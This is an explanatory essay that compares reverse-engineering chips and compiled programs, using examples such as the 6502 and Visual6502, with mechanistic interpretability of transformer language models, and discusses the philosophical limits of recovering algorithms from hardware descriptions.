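# Reverse-engineering large neural networks compared with reverse-engineering digital hardware

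## Computers and neural networks, described from parts to purpose

Reverse-engineering means figuring out how a finished system works by examining it, without its design documents. Engineers do this to computer chips and compiled programs. Mechanistic interpretability, a field that took shape around 2020, tries to do it to neural networks, the trained systems behind current language models. No design documents ever existed for the mechanisms these networks learn. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

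Researchers who reverse-engineer neural networks often explain their aim by comparing it to reverse-engineering software. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) likened it to a programmer trying to turn a complicated binary back into readable source code. Source code is the text that a programmer writes. A compiler translates it into a binary, the machine code that a processor executes, and usually removes much of what made the text readable, such as names and comments. How far the comparison holds depends on how computers and neural networks work, and both are easiest to understand starting from their smallest parts.

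### From transistor to stored program

A transistor in a digital chip works as a switch. The voltage on its control terminal determines whether current can flow between the other two terminals. High voltage stands for 1 and low voltage for 0. Most chips use two complementary types of transistor. An n-type transistor conducts when the control voltage is high, and a p-type conducts when it is low.

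A few transistors make a logic gate, a small circuit whose output depends on its inputs by a fixed rule. The Oxford lecture *Transistors and logic gates* builds a gate from four transistors. Two n-type transistors are in series between the output and ground, and two p-type transistors are in parallel between the output and the power supply. When both inputs are 1, both n-type transistors conduct and pull the output down to 0. When either input is 0, the path to ground breaks, at least one p-type transistor conducts, and the output rises to 1. Engineers call this gate NAND, for "not and", and NAND gates alone can compute any logical function.

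Addition is one such function. A half-adder adds two bits and produces a sum bit and a carry bit, as in column addition, where you write one digit down and carry the other. The table gives the NAND gate's output and the half-adder's two outputs for every possible input.

| a | b | a NAND b | carry | sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

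Five NAND gates produce both outputs. Writing n for NAND(a, b):

sum = NAND(NAND(a, n), NAND(b, n))

carry = NAND(n, n)

That makes twenty transistors, and no single one of them does anything that looks like adding.

Adding longer numbers requires a full adder, which adds three bits, one from each number and the carry from the column to the right. Nand2Tetris' *Boolean Arithmetic*, a chapter from a course on building a computer from simple gates, makes the full adder from two half-adders and one extra gate, then chains full adders together, one per column. Take 1001 + 0101, which is 9 + 5. The rightmost column gives 0 and carries 1, the next gives 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, and the remaining two give 1 each, so the result is 1110, or 14. The designer then treats the adder as a single block and stops thinking about its gates. Dive into Systems' *Logic Gates*, from an open textbook on computer systems,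 describes chip design as building larger blocks from smaller ones in this way at every scale, up to the complete processor.

The next block up is the arithmetic logic unit, or ALU, which has control inputs that select one of several operations. In Hack, the course's teaching computer, six control bits determine what the ALU does with two 16-bit numbers x and y. The setting 000010 produces x + y, and 000000 produces the bit-by-bit AND of x and y. Only one control bit differs between them, and the wiring is the same.

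None of these circuits can store anything, because their outputs depend only on their current inputs. Storage starts with the flip-flop, which outputs whatever its input was one clock tick earlier. Nand2Tetris' *Sequential Logic* describes a one-bit register that feeds a flip-flop's output back to its input, with a "load" bit that selects between keeping the old value and taking a new one. Sixteen one-bit registers side by side hold a 16-bit number, and a large bank of numbered registers is a memory.

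A processor combines an ALU, a few registers and a control unit. One register, the program counter, holds the address of the next instruction. The processor fetches that instruction from memory, decodes it, executes it, determines which comes next, and repeats. A Hack instruction is a 16-bit number, and in instructions that compute something, six of the bits are the ALU's control bits. A program is therefore a list of numbers that configure the processor one step at a time.

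This is the stored-program design. In *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (1945), von Neumann separated the instructions that define a particular problem from the general control parts that carry out any instructions. J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, who led the engineering team he was advising, disputed his credit for the idea. According to Dive into Systems' *What von Neumann Knew*, all modern processors follow this model. Nisan and Schocken write in *Computer Architecture* that, as a result, the same hardware can behave completely differently each time someone loads a different program. They also note that instructions and data look exactly alike in memory.

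Engineers who reverse-engineer a chip try to recover its netlist, the full list of its components and the connections between them, while those who reverse-engineer a program start from the binary.

### From weight to next token

The smallest part of a neural network is a weight, a number that multiplies another number. An artificial neuron takes several inputs, multiplies each by its own weight, adds the results and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1, the total is −2, so the neuron outputs 0. If the second weight were 1, it would output 4. The weights are learned in training rather than chosen by hand. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them a little at a time, over a vast number of examples, to improve the network's predictions.

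Current language models use a network design called the transformer. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model first looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in a table it learned in training. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer then adds something to the vector at every token position. Researchers call each of these running sums a residual stream.

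With x for the residual stream, one layer performs two updates:

x ← x + attention(x)

x ← x + MLP(x)

The attention step moves information between positions. Consider a model that has to continue "The keys to the cabinet". The next word should be "are" and not "is", but the last token is "cabinet", which is singular. Something has to bring the plural from "keys" to the last position, and only attention can do that. An attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel. For the vector x_i at position i, a head computes

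head(x)_i = Σ a_ij · x_j · W_OV, summed over all positions j up to and including i

The numbers a_ij, which are positive and add up to 1, determine how much the head takes from each position. The head computes them by comparing x_i with each x_j through a second learned matrix, W_QK. The matrix W_OV determines what the head copies from those positions and in what form it adds the result. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two operations are separate, so a researcher can study where a head takes information from independently of what it moves.

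The MLP (multilayer perceptron) step, which many papers call the feed-forward network, works on each position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries. Each neuron has one set of weights for reading and another for writing. Its activation depends on how strongly the current vector matches the pattern in its reading weights. The layer then adds the neuron's vector of writing weights, scaled by the activation, to the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) relays a common comparison with a memory, in which the reading weights are keys and the writing weights are the stored values. It also notes that modern models rescale the vector before each update to keep training stable, a step the two update lines leave out.

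GPT-3, a language model from 2020, stacks 96 of these layers. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities. *Failure by Interference* (2025) describes the next token as typically either a random draw from those probabilities or the most probable token. The program around the model appends that token to the text and runs the network again.

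Every head and every MLP only adds to the residual stream. The final vector is therefore the original token vector plus everything the layers contributed, so a researcher can split the score of "are" into a share from each component. These shares cover only direct effects. A head in layer 3 may matter mostly because a neuron in layer 20 uses its output. That effect still travels through the residual stream, which is the only channel between components, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out in a formal proposition.

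### Chip, architecture, weights and activations

People say "the network" and mean any of four things.

| | What it is | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | The physical processor that does the arithmetic, usually a GPU (graphics processing unit) | When someone runs the model on different machines |
| Architecture | The plan: how many layers, heads and neurons, and which operations in which order | When developers design a new model |
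| Weights | The numbers that training produced | During training; afterwards they stay fixed |
| Activations | The numbers that the network computes on the way from one input to its output | With every input |

The GPU is an ordinary digital chip with gates, adders and registers. It runs an ordinary program that multiplies and adds, and it could run a video game instead. Two models can share an architecture and behave quite differently because their weights differ. Interpretability researchers usually compare the weights to a program's binary. The a_ij in an attention head are often called "attention weights", but they are activations, because the head computes them afresh for each input.

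Anyone who has the model can inspect all four. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) contrast this with the brain, whose internal workings researchers cannot measure, copy or manipulate nearly as completely. Networks are therefore hard to understand for reasons other than missing data.

### Levels of description

The vision neuroscientist David Marr separated three questions about any system that processes information: what problem it solves, what algorithm it uses, and what physical parts carry out that algorithm. A 2024 paper by He, Achterberg and colleagues illustrates these questions with a supermarket cash register. The problem is addition. The algorithm might add decimal digits, starting with the rightmost column and carrying when a column reaches ten, or it might use binary or Roman numerals. The parts might be gearwheels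 or silicon. Answering one question does not fully determine the answers to the others, since gearwheels and silicon can both carry out the decimal method, and a silicon register can use decimal or binary.

The same authors apply the levels to a language model. "It completes sentences grammatically" describes the problem it solves. "It finds the subject of the sentence, determines whether the subject is singular or plural, and picks the matching verb" describes an algorithm. "These neurons encode whether the subject is singular or plural" describes the parts. Neurons are numbers in a GPU's memory, not physical parts like gearwheels. By convention, the bottom level for a network means its neurons, heads and weights, and the chip is one level below them.

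A model's training task leaves the middle level largely undetermined. Beckmann and Queloz observe that a model can predict the next token by reciting memorised text, by shallow statistical rules of thumb or by more general mechanisms, and that one model may use all three. Mechanistic interpretability focuses mainly on this middle level. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define the field as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. Sharkey and colleagues judge understanding by whether it lets someone predict what the network will do, even on unfamiliar inputs, or control or improve it.

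### Taking a network apart

According to Sharkey and colleagues, reverse-engineering follows the same steps for an engine, a piece of software or a neural network. The investigator breaks the object into parts, proposes what each part does and how the parts interact, and tests the proposal. If the test fails, the investigator looks for a better way to divide the object or a better account of its parts.

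Some of this work is observation, such as inspecting weights or recording which inputs activate a neuron. Observation alone can show that an activation correlates with plural subjects, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers intervene, for example by ablation, which means removing or overwriting a component to see how the output changes. In the cabinet example, a researcher could set one head's output to zero, or to its average over many texts, and check whether the model still prefers "are". Researchers have also applied ablation to a simulated 6502, a microprocessor from the 1970s, by disabling single transistors.

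Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another to test its effect. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and records its activations, then runs it on "The key to the cabinet" and overwrites one head's output with the recorded value. If the prediction moves from "is" towards "are", that output carries the difference between singular and plural in this pair of sentences. Ablation would show only that the model relies on the head for something.

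Comparing chips with networks raises three main questions. The first is why a complete description of a computer's hardware does not reveal the algorithm it runs, even though engineers do recover designs and programs. The second is how well the comparison fits a network, which never had a programmer or any source code to recover. The third is what changes with size, since a method that works on a network small enough to read weight by weight may be useless on one with hundreds of billions of weights.

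## Why a complete description of the hardware does not reveal the algorithm

An engineer who has a processor's netlist can work out what the processor does with any instruction, because the circuits that decode and execute instructions are part of the wiring. But the netlist does not include the instructions themselves, which are in memory. The argument has three steps:

1. A general-purpose processor runs whatever program is in its memory.
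2. Changing the program leaves the netlist as it was.
3. The netlist is therefore compatible with every program the processor could run, and nobody can work out from it alone which one is running.

The 6502, the 1970s microprocessor mentioned above, illustrates how many programs are consistent with one hardware description. Its data sheet from MOS Technology (1985) lists 56 instructions and up to 65K bytes of memory, which CPCWiki describes as 256 pages of 256 bytes, or 65,536 bytes. At eight bits per byte, a full memory has 524,288 bits and 2^524,288 possible contents, a number with 157,827 digits. Most of these contents are useless as programs, and many differ only in bytes that the program never reads. But they include every program that fits in the chip's memory, and the netlist is the same for all of them.

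Computers are designed so that the same hardware can run many different algorithms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) traces this idea to Alan Turing, who showed in the 1930s that a single machine can do the work of any other if it receives a coded description of that machine as instructions. Because a computer doesn't have to be rebuilt for each new task, its wiring contains very little information about the task.

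### Two ways to multiply 6 by 7

The 6502 can add, subtract and shift, but NESdev's *Instruction reference* lists no multiply instruction. A programmer has to build multiplication out of other operations, and there is more than one way to do it. Both programs below multiply 6, stored at memory address 16, by 7, stored at address 17. The running total is in a register called the accumulator, or A.

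The first program adds 6 to the total seven times.

```
        LDA #0       put 0 in A
        LDX 17       copy the number at address 17 into register X
again:  CLC          clear the carry bit
        ADC 16       add the number at address 16 to A
        DEX          subtract 1 from X
        BNE again    if X is not yet 0, go back to "again"
```

The second program uses the shift-and-add method. It is the core of a routine by White Flame and rkujawa (2003), in *mul_8bit_to_8bits*, with the labels renamed. Shifting a binary number one place left doubles it, and shifting it one place right halves it.

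```
        LDA #0       put 0 in A
        BEQ enter    go to "enter"
add:    CLC          clear the carry bit
        ADC 16       add the number at address 16 to A
double: ASL 16       double the number at address 16
enter:  LSR 17       halve the number at address 17, dropping any remainder
        BCS add      if there was a remainder, go to "add"
        BNE double   if the halved number is not yet 0, go to "double"
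```

This works because 7 is 1 + 2 + 4, so 6 × 7 is 6 + 12 + 24. The program doubles the 6 at each pass, and the remainders from halving the 7 determine which of these numbers it adds.

| Pass | Total, repeated addition | Total, shift-and-add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 18 | 42 |
| 4 | 24 | finished |
| 5 | 30 | |
| 6 | 36 | |
| 7 | 42 | |

An observer who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell the two programs apart. Both return 42 in this example, and they return the same byte for all 65,536 possible pairs of inputs. When the product is too large for one byte, both keep only its last eight bits. Neural networks that learn the same task can also end up with different algorithms.

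Measuring how long a multiplication takes would help identify the algorithm. Each pass of repeated addition takes ten clock cycles. The *6502 Family CPU Reference* gives two each for CLC and DEX, illnes' *Detailed Instruction Reference* gives three for ADC, and the jump back takes three. Multiplying 1 by 200 this way takes 2,004 cycles, while shift-and-add takes 143 because 200 has only eight binary digits. The timing wouldn't prove which algorithm was used, since a programmer could pad the faster program with instructions that do nothing.

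An observer who has the netlist finds an adder and a shift circuit but no multiplier, so the hardware cannot multiply in a single step. It could still be running either program, or many others, because the wiring is the same whichever program is in memory.

An observer who can read the memory finds two different lists of numbers:

- Repeated addition: 169 0 166 17 24 101 16 202 208 250
- Shift-and-add: 169 0 240 5 24 101 16 6 16 70 17 176 247 208 248

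The programs differ in these lists, but the lists are meaningless without the processor. The number 101 means "add" only because the 6502 decodes it that way. The 6 in the second list is the code for doubling and the 6 at address 16 is a number to multiply, but the two bytes are identical. An observer who also has the netlist, or a manual that describes the same decoding rules, and knows where the processor starts can decode every instruction and tell the programs apart.

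Even then, the steps of the algorithm do not correspond to separate parts of the chip. In repeated addition, the same ALU adds 6 to the total and lowers the counter, so no separate piece of silicon does the counting. In *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, Schierwagen (2018) warns against expecting such a match in brains, because one function may be spread over many parts and one part may serve several functions. Schierwagen also notes that an ability can usually be broken down into simpler ones in several ways, each of which would be enough to produce it. Multiplication on the 6502 can likewise be broken down in more than one way.

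### One algorithm on many machines

The same algorithm can also run on very different hardware. Shift-and-add works on paper, where it is known as Russian peasant multiplication. To multiply 6 by 7, a person repeatedly doubles the 6 and halves the 7, dropping any remainder, which gives the rows 6 and 7, 12 and 3, and 24 and 1. Adding the left-hand numbers that stand next to an odd number gives 42. A silicon chip can follow the same steps, and so could a machine made of relays, which are electromagnetic switches.

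The same algorithm can run on very different physical parts, which philosophers call multiple realisability. In his 1990 lecture *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle collects some of the odder examples from other writers: computers made of cogs, water pipes, pigeons trained to peck, and cats that pull open gates when they strain towards a mouse. He also gives the more ordinary example of long division, where a person and a computer can follow exactly the same procedure. Marr allows for this by separating the algorithm from the physical parts.

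Some circuits do only one thing, and their wiring is enough to reveal how they do it. The half-adder described earlier has no memory, so an engineer with its netlist can work out the outputs for each of the four possible inputs. An engineer can also see the method in a longer adder's netlist, where the carry passes from each column to the next. A chip with its program in permanent read-only memory is an intermediate case, because a netlist that includes the memory's contents also includes the program.

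A radio is another device with a fixed function. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) takes up the biologist Yuri Lazebnik's question of whether a biologist could fix a radio. An engineer would trace the components, draw the circuit diagram and understand how the radio works. Brown contrasts this with imaginary neuroscientists who come across a computer. They measure its voltages and the heat from each part, probe single points in the processor, and study a hundred machines damaged with a hammer. They learn which parts are active during which tasks, and which parts each task requires, but not how the computer works. Brown concludes that neuroscience needs theories of mechanism as well as more data. By the stored-program argument, the radio is also easier to understand because a complete circuit diagram explains it, whereas even a perfect diagram of the computer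 would leave out its software.

### Missing information and missing understanding

A description of a machine can fail to reveal its algorithm for two reasons. It may leave out information, as when it covers the chip but not the program, or it may contain all the information in a form that nobody can interpret.

Someone who has a chip's netlist, the contents of its memory and the current values of its registers can simulate the chip cycle by cycle and predict its response to any input. If the program is only ten bytes long, they will soon understand it too. With a program that fills most of the memory, though, they can simulate the chip perfectly and still have no idea what the program is for or how it works.

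If a neural network's weights are published, anyone with the weights and the architecture has enough information to compute every activation and output, but still has to work out what algorithm the network uses. When a company sells access to a model but keeps the weights secret, people outside the company lack even that complete description. The company's own researchers have the weights but still have to work out the algorithm.

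The neuroscientists Gao and Ganguli observed that people can simulate artificial neural networks completely, yet most machine-learning researchers would agree that they do not understand these networks. Gurushankar and Grover (2021) cite this observation in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* and therefore do not count a simulation as reverse-engineering. They require a short summary of the system that is good enough to find the smallest set of changes that would make it behave in some other desired way.

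One example is a square grid of connected nodes in which a message travels along the diagonal from one corner to the opposite one. A grid with 1,000 nodes on each side has a million nodes, and a full description has to cover every one. But a short rule can redirect the message to any chosen node by changing each node on a straight path from there to the diagonal. The rule needs only a few fixed instructions and the chosen node's two coordinates, which take about 20 bits. A complete simulation of the grid would contain the same information, but a person would still have to notice that the message follows the diagonal.

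This definition sets a high standard, and it suits a system with a simple plan. A large network may not have a summary as short as "the message follows the diagonal". If it doesn't, the second gap may be due partly to the network itself and not only to poor methods.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem seems to make the second gap permanent. It concerns Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory. A machine's language is the set of inputs it accepts. According to the theorem, if some machines' languages have a property and others lack it, then whether an arbitrary machine's language has that property is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure gives the right answer for every machine. This means, for example, that no procedure can correctly determine for every ordinary program whether it multiplies its two inputs.

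Suppose a procedure could tell, from a complete description of any program, whether that program multiplies its two inputs. For any program P, we could write a new program that first runs P and then multiplies its two inputs. The new program returns their product if P stops and returns nothing if P runs forever, so the procedure would reveal whether P ever stops. It follows from Turing's work that no procedure can do this for every program.

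Gurushankar and Grover extend the result to their own definition of reverse-engineering. Suppose a procedure could always find the fewest changes that would give a system some desired behaviour. The fewest changes would be zero only if the system already behaved that way, so the procedure could be used to decide whether any system has that behaviour. Rice's theorem shows that this is undecidable. Therefore, no procedure can reverse-engineer every system in the class they consider, no matter how long a summary they allow.

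Their proof requires nodes that can hold infinitely many different values. They also show that when the set of values is finite, the system is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. All real computers are finite in this sense. A transformer is too, since a computer stores each of its numbers in a fixed number of bits and each pass ends after the last layer.

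You can always find out whether a finite machine that receives no new input ever stops by running it until it either stops or returns to an earlier state, after which it will repeat itself forever. But this can take far too long. A 6502 with full memory has more than 2^524,288 states. The fastest version in the data sheet runs at 4 megahertz, or about 10^14 cycles a year, so the worst case would take more than 10^157,812 years. Testing a language model on every possible input is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different texts of 100 tokens.

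Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but people can still understand a particular program, as the two multiplication programs show. The theorem also concerns what a program computes, not how it does so. For real chips and networks, the obstacle is the number of possibilities, and investigators overcome it by finding structure that lets them avoid checking most of them.

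### Whether a physical object runs one program rather than another

All of this assumes there is a fact about which program a chip is running. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued against that assumption.

Putnam's argument appeared in 1988, in an appendix to the book *Representation and Reality*. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, quotes it at length and then criticises it. Take an ordinary object such as a rock and watch it from 12:00 to 12:07. Putnam argues that its exact physical state never repeats, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it. Let s1 to s7 be the physical states it passes through in each of the seven minutes. Now take a simple machine that alternates between two states, A and B, and define two states of the rock:

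a = s1 or s3 or s5 or s7

b = s2 or s4 or s6

During those seven minutes the rock passes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which matches the machine step for step. The same construction works for any finite automaton without inputs, so Putnam concludes that the rock implements all of them.

Machines with inputs and outputs are harder to match, and for them Putnam makes the more limited claim that any object with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton with the same inputs and outputs. If that were true, a 6502 running repeated addition would also be running shift-and-add, and there would be no hidden algorithm to find. Chalmers gives a more extreme example, in which one machine outputs zero whatever its input, while another does a long calculation to determine whether its input is prime and then outputs zero either way. On Putnam's view, a device that implements the first also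 implements the second.

In Searle's version of the argument, a wall is running WordStar, a word processor popular in the 1980s, because its many molecules move in so many ways that some pattern of movement must match the program's formal structure. Searle accepts that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. His deeper objection is that computational states are "not discovered within the physics, they are assigned to the physics". Symbols are not a physical property like mass, so someone has to decide that a certain voltage counts as 1.

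Chalmers replies that matching what happened on one occasion is not enough. To implement a machine, an object must go to state b whenever it is in state a, however it got there. With slightly different weather, the rock might have gone from a to a different state. The match must also cover steps the machine could have taken but did not. Putnam's construction reproduces only a trace, the sequence of states in a single run. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article has a similar example of a rock that warms in the morning sun. Its rising temperatures can stand for 0, 1, 0, 1, but in the evening the same rock at the same temperature would cool instead.

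Chalmers acknowledges that this reply does not settle the matter. Suppose an object contains a reliable clock and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. Each combination of clock time and dial setting is a separate physical state, and there are enough of these states to match every possible step of any automaton without inputs. An object that also keeps a record of its inputs can match any automaton with the same inputs and outputs. The machine that always outputs zero would therefore count as testing for primes after all, if it kept such a record.

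Chalmers's solution is to describe the state of a machine as a list of separate parts instead of a single label. Each part must correspond to its own region of the object, and the parts must affect one another as the machine's rules require. Very few objects meet this condition for a complicated program. In a false match, every part would have to carry a record of all the others, and with three parts it would triple in size at every step, growing about 5 × 10^47 times larger after 100 steps.

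The multiplication programs show what this condition adds. They agree on every ordinary input but respond differently to a change in the middle of a run. If the byte at address 17 is overwritten with 2 after each program's first pass, when the total is 6, repeated addition still returns 42 because it copied the 7 into a register at the start. Shift-and-add returns 30.

Chalmers's account leaves the enormous false matches logically possible, and its demand for separate regions may be too strict, since ordinary computers often move a value from one place in memory to another. Jack Copeland has a more practical objection to Putnam and Searle, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia's article. He argues that nobody can match a wall to WordStar without first working out what WordStar does, so the wall does none of the computing.

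Part of Searle's point still holds despite these replies. Calling a high voltage 1 is a convention, and under the opposite convention the half-adder's carry output computes "or" instead of "and". But once an engineer has chosen a convention, the result of overwriting address 17 does not depend on how anyone interprets the chip. Chalmers also accepts that a single object can implement several machines at once, and holds that each description of the object as a particular machine is either true or false.

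In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a reply to Chalmers, Bishop (2002) claims that over a limited period, every open physical system implements the trace of a program's run on a particular input. This is a weaker claim than Putnam's. Bishop is arguing against the idea that mental states are computational states. A trace may matter in that debate, but it is much less useful for reverse-engineering, because an account that matches only the recorded runs gives an engineer no reason to expect it to hold for the next input or after someone changes a part.

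## How engineers recover the design of a chip or the source of a program

Engineers recover a chip's design in two stages. They first turn the physical chip into a netlist, and then turn the netlist into registers, arithmetic and control logic that a person can follow. In *SoK* (2026), Karadağ, Klix and colleagues review 187 papers on this work, which runs roughly as follows:

| Step | Starts with | Produces | Where errors enter |
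|---|---|---|---|
| Open the package | Packaged chip | Bare chip | Acid or tools scratch the chip |
| Remove and photograph the layers | Bare chip | Overlapping pictures of each layer | Uneven removal destroys some features and leaves residue on others |
| Join and align the pictures | Overlapping pictures | One image per layer | Misalignment breaks wires or joins separate ones |
| Identify transistors, gates and wires | Layer images | Labelled map | Dust hides features, and close wires look like one |
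| Extract the netlist | Labelled map | Gates and their connections | Earlier mistakes become false breaks and short circuits |
| Group gates into words and registers | Netlist | Multi-bit registers and operations | Design software has merged or duplicated gates |
| Find modules and state machines | Registers and operations | Adders, counters, control logic | Control circuits are tangled together |
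| Recover the algorithm and simulate it | Modules | A description that matches the chip's behaviour | Tests miss rare behaviour |

### From a chip to a netlist

The designers of the 6502 drew it by hand, and no digital version of the design was available. In 2009 three enthusiasts set out to recover one from the chip itself, in a project called Visual6502. *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action* (James, Silverman and Silverman, 2010) describes how they photographed the chip's surface, stripped it down to its lowest layer and photographed that too. James then spent about a month tracing the outlines of the wires, contacts and conducting regions. According to Visual6502's *F.A.Q*, the team had tried to automate the tracing, but correcting the errors caused by dirt and damage was more work than drawing everything by hand.

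Software derived the netlist from the shapes, for example by identifying a transistor wherever a gate wire crosses a conducting region. The team made 8 errors in more than 20,000 components and caught them all while drawing. The finished netlist has 3,510 transistors.

To test the netlist, the team simulated the chip together with the Atari 2600's video chip, which they had recovered in the same way, and ran Space Invaders and Pitfall on the two. The netlist does not contain the games' programs, which came from a separate, emulated memory according to the slides of James, Silverman and Silverman (2010). Cox (2011), in *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World*, infers from the games that the netlist is correct or very close, though they would not have revealed a fault in a circuit that neither uses. The simulation also treats transistors as perfect switches with no delay, so it reproduces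 the chip's logic but not its exact voltages.

The team did all this without needing to know what any of the 6502's instructions do. Their simulation was almost perfect, but they said hardly anyone except the original designers understood how the circuit carries out those instructions. Michael Steil later studied the netlist to explain some of the chip's undocumented features, and other researchers used the simulation to test methods from neuroscience.

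In the second case, the investigators wanted only one part of the chip. The Mifare Classic is a contactless card used for public transport, including London's Oyster card. *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* (2008), by Nohl, Evans and colleagues, describes how they recovered the card's cipher, which had been secret for 14 years. They dissolved the plastic card in acetone and polished away the chip's six layers with very fine abrasives. Even a slight tilt cut through several layers at once, so they had to piece each layer together from several sets of photographs.

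The chip has several thousand logic gates but only about 70 types. The team marked an example of each type, and their software took under ten minutes to find every other gate that looked the same. They then labelled each type's function by hand.

They knew the cipher used 48-bit keys, so they looked for a register of at least 48 bits and several XOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs differ. They found both in one corner, next to a circuit with an output but no input, which appeared to be a random number generator. They traced the wires in these two parts by hand, and caught mistakes by repeating the work and running statistical tests. For example, they expected certain parts of a good cipher to output 0 and 1 equally often.

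The team could not tell from the circuit in what order the key and the card's ID number entered the cipher. They had not traced the control logic, and they note that even complete knowledge of the hardware would not have given them the contents of the memory. So they experimented with a working card and reader, changing the key and the ID together and looking for pairs of changes that cancelled out. From the pattern of these pairs, they worked out the order of the inputs and the structure of the 48-bit register, which matched what they had found in the photographs.

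Few published studies have tried this on modern chips. Most of the work that Karadağ and colleagues review concerns manufacturing processes introduced between 1999 and 2010, and none covers the newest type of transistor. They also note that recovering a perfect netlist requires several copies of the chip, because a mistake in removing a layer cannot be undone.

### From a netlist to an algorithm

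Hardware designers now usually write code at the register-transfer level (RTL) instead of drawing gates. The code specifies what each register should receive at each clock tick, and software translates it into gates. Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues (2019) note in *Hardware Reverse Engineering* that the analyst therefore lacks meaningful names, the boundaries between modules, and the hierarchy that shows which modules belong to which.

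In *Stealing Maggie's Secrets*, Klix, Albartus and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a chip in the iPhone 7 that Apple calls Maggie, starting from its gates. Maggie is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that a configuration file can wire up as almost any circuit. The team found this file in the phone's firmware and converted it into a netlist of 5,046 gates without needing acid or a microscope. Thirty-six connections were missing an end, and the team repaired them once they understood the surrounding circuits.

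The team began by grouping single bits into words. If 16 flip-flops load new values on the same control signal and exchange data with the same neighbours, they are probably one 16-bit register. The order of the bits is harder to recover. In an adder, the path of the carry shows the order, and the team's software copied it to the registers connected to each adder. To confirm that a group of gates was an adder, the team used a solver, a program that can prove that two formulas agree for every input. They assigned 83% of the gates to a structure.

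The control logic was harder. It consists of state machines, circuits that store which step of a procedure the chip has reached and determine the next one. Engineers commonly find them by looking for small groups of flip-flops that feed back into themselves. In Maggie, more than 5,000 gates formed a single loop, so this method could not isolate individual state machines.

The team had so far used mainly static analysis, which examines a system without running it. They then turned to dynamic analysis, which observes the system as it runs. They placed a small circuit board between Maggie and the rest of the phone, recorded the signals going in and out, and played the inputs into a simulation of the netlist, so they only had to follow the data through states that the chip actually reached. Four units that multiply and add did almost all the calculation. The team wrote a short Python program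 that repeated their steps, and its results matched the recorded outputs.

They still didn't know what the calculation was for. A signal-processing expert could work from the Python program without knowing anything about the netlist. The calculation turned out to be a set of filters and a controller that keep the phone's vibration motor moving as intended, for instance to imitate the click of a home button. Such complete recoveries are rare. Karadağ and colleagues find that most researchers stop once they have identified registers and modules, and that almost all assume an error-free netlist.

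### From a binary to readable code

The repeated-addition program for the 6502 is short enough to follow through every step of reverse-engineering software:

169 0 166 17 24 101 16 202 208 250

Disassembly turns these bytes back into instructions. The 6502's manual defines 169 as "put the next byte in A", so the first two bytes put 0 in A. The result depends on starting in the right place. A disassembler that starts at the fourth byte reads 17 and 24 as a single logical "or" instruction, although 17 is an address and 24 is a separate instruction that clears the carry bit. Such mistakes are easy to make in real binaries, which often mix instructions with data.

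Next, the engineer builds a control-flow graph, which divides the program into blocks that always run from start to finish and connects them with arrows for the possible jumps. This program has two blocks. The first sets A to 0 and copies a number into register X. The second adds to A, subtracts 1 from X, and either repeats or ends. An arrow from the second block to itself marks the loop.

Data-flow analysis then traces where each value comes from and where the program uses it. The program loads the number at address 17 into X, then only counts X down and checks whether it is zero, so X must be a loop counter. The carry bit is always 0 when the addition starts, so engineers can leave it out of the description.

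A decompiler combines these results into code that resembles C, a common programming language:

```
total = 0;
count = b;
do {
    total = total + a;
    count = count - 1;
} while (count != 0);
```

A real decompiler would print placeholders such as v1 and v2, because the original names are gone. The shift-and-add program would decompile to a different loop. Neither loop would contain the word "multiply", so the analyst has to work out what the loop computes.

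Analysts rarely do these steps by hand. IDA Pro, a commercial tool, and Ghidra, a free one from the US National Security Agency, do most of them before a person looks at the program. The tools identify the file format and processor, follow jumps and calls from the starting point, and divide the code into functions. They also recognise many standard library functions, infer the types of variables, and list every place that uses a given function or piece of text. This can take hours on a large binary. The tools can still fail to follow jumps whose destination the program calculates while running.

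Dynamic analysis helps with such jumps. A debugger can pause the program at any instruction and show its registers and memory, including the destination of the next jump. But it shows only what happens during a particular run, so a malicious program that waits for a certain date may do nothing unusual while the analyst is watching.

### What makes recovery possible

Both procedures depend on patterns that the people and tools followed when making the system. Obfuscation deliberately makes a system hard to understand by disrupting these patterns.

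| What analysts rely on | How it helps | How obfuscation interferes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard cells | Chips reuse a small library of gates, so an analyst has to identify each type only once | Different gates look identical |
| A clock | Registers change only at clock ticks, so an analyst can study the logic between them separately | Registers move to other places in the logic |
| A known instruction set | A manual gives the meaning of every instruction | The program uses an invented instruction set and carries its own interpreter |
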